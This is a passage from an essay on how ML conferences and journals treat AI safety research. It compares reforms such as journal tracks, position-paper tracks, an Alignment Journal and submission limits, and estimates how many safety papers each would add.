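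Presenting journal papers at conferences avoids most of these problems. Experts reviewed the 88 journal papers at NeurIPS 2026 on the papers' own schedule, and the work still gets a conference audience. At present this does little for safety research. Judging by their listed titles, about four of the 88 papers are safety research in a fairly narrow sense. One detects malicious prompts, one finds poisoned training data, one studies circuits inside networks, and one is an index of AI companies' openness. Their 4.5% share is a little below safety's share at the conferences, though with so few papers the difference could easily be chance. None of the four looks like conceptual work. If NeurIPS added the Alignment Journal to the journals it draws on, conceptual papers could get both specialist reviewers and a general audience.

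One could test for isolation by tracking citations to safety papers with similar review scores, some published at a main conference and some at a safety venue. If people who had never written about safety cited the safety-venue papers as often as the others, the worry about isolation would be mostly unfounded.

### Topic and measurability

Some of the reforms try to make room for work without a benchmark score or to improve how reviewers judge it, while only a few favour safety as a topic.

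| Reform | Favours safety as a topic? | Helps work that is hard to measure? | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, concept and negative-results types | No | Yes, if papers clear the higher bar | In use at NeurIPS 2026 |
| Evaluations track | No | No, but it helps people create new measures | In use at NeurIPS |
| Position-paper tracks | No | Yes | In use at ICML and NeurIPS |
| Refutations track | No | Somewhat | Reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026 |
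| Risk statement | Yes | No | Proposed in 2022 |
| Author feedback and review credits | No | Only if they reward careful reviewing | Proposed |
| Submission limits | No | Only if they are tight | In use at ICLR 2027 and arXiv |
| Alignment Journal | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| Separate safety conference | Yes | Depends on its reviewers | No large one yet |

Prizes for safety research would also favour the topic, and could reward either measurable or conceptual work.

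Which column matters more depends on why safety research lags. If reviewers only want something they can check, reforms in the third column should help safety even if no one favours it. If reviewers also prefer capabilities, the same reforms will help exploratory capability work more than conceptual safety work, because a sympathetic reviewer will find it easier to imagine the benefits of a new kind of network than of a new theory of deception.

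Even with fair reviewers, a reform that ignores topic would mostly benefit subjects other than safety. If NeurIPS accepted 200 more concept papers a year and 8.3% of them were about safety, the subject's share at the two 2026 conferences, that would add about 17 safety papers and 183 others, some of which would make AI systems more capable. A small alignment journal that published two papers a month would add 24 safety papers a year. The 17 NeurIPS papers would probably do more for their authors' careers, at least until hiring committees had learned how far to trust the journal's reviews.
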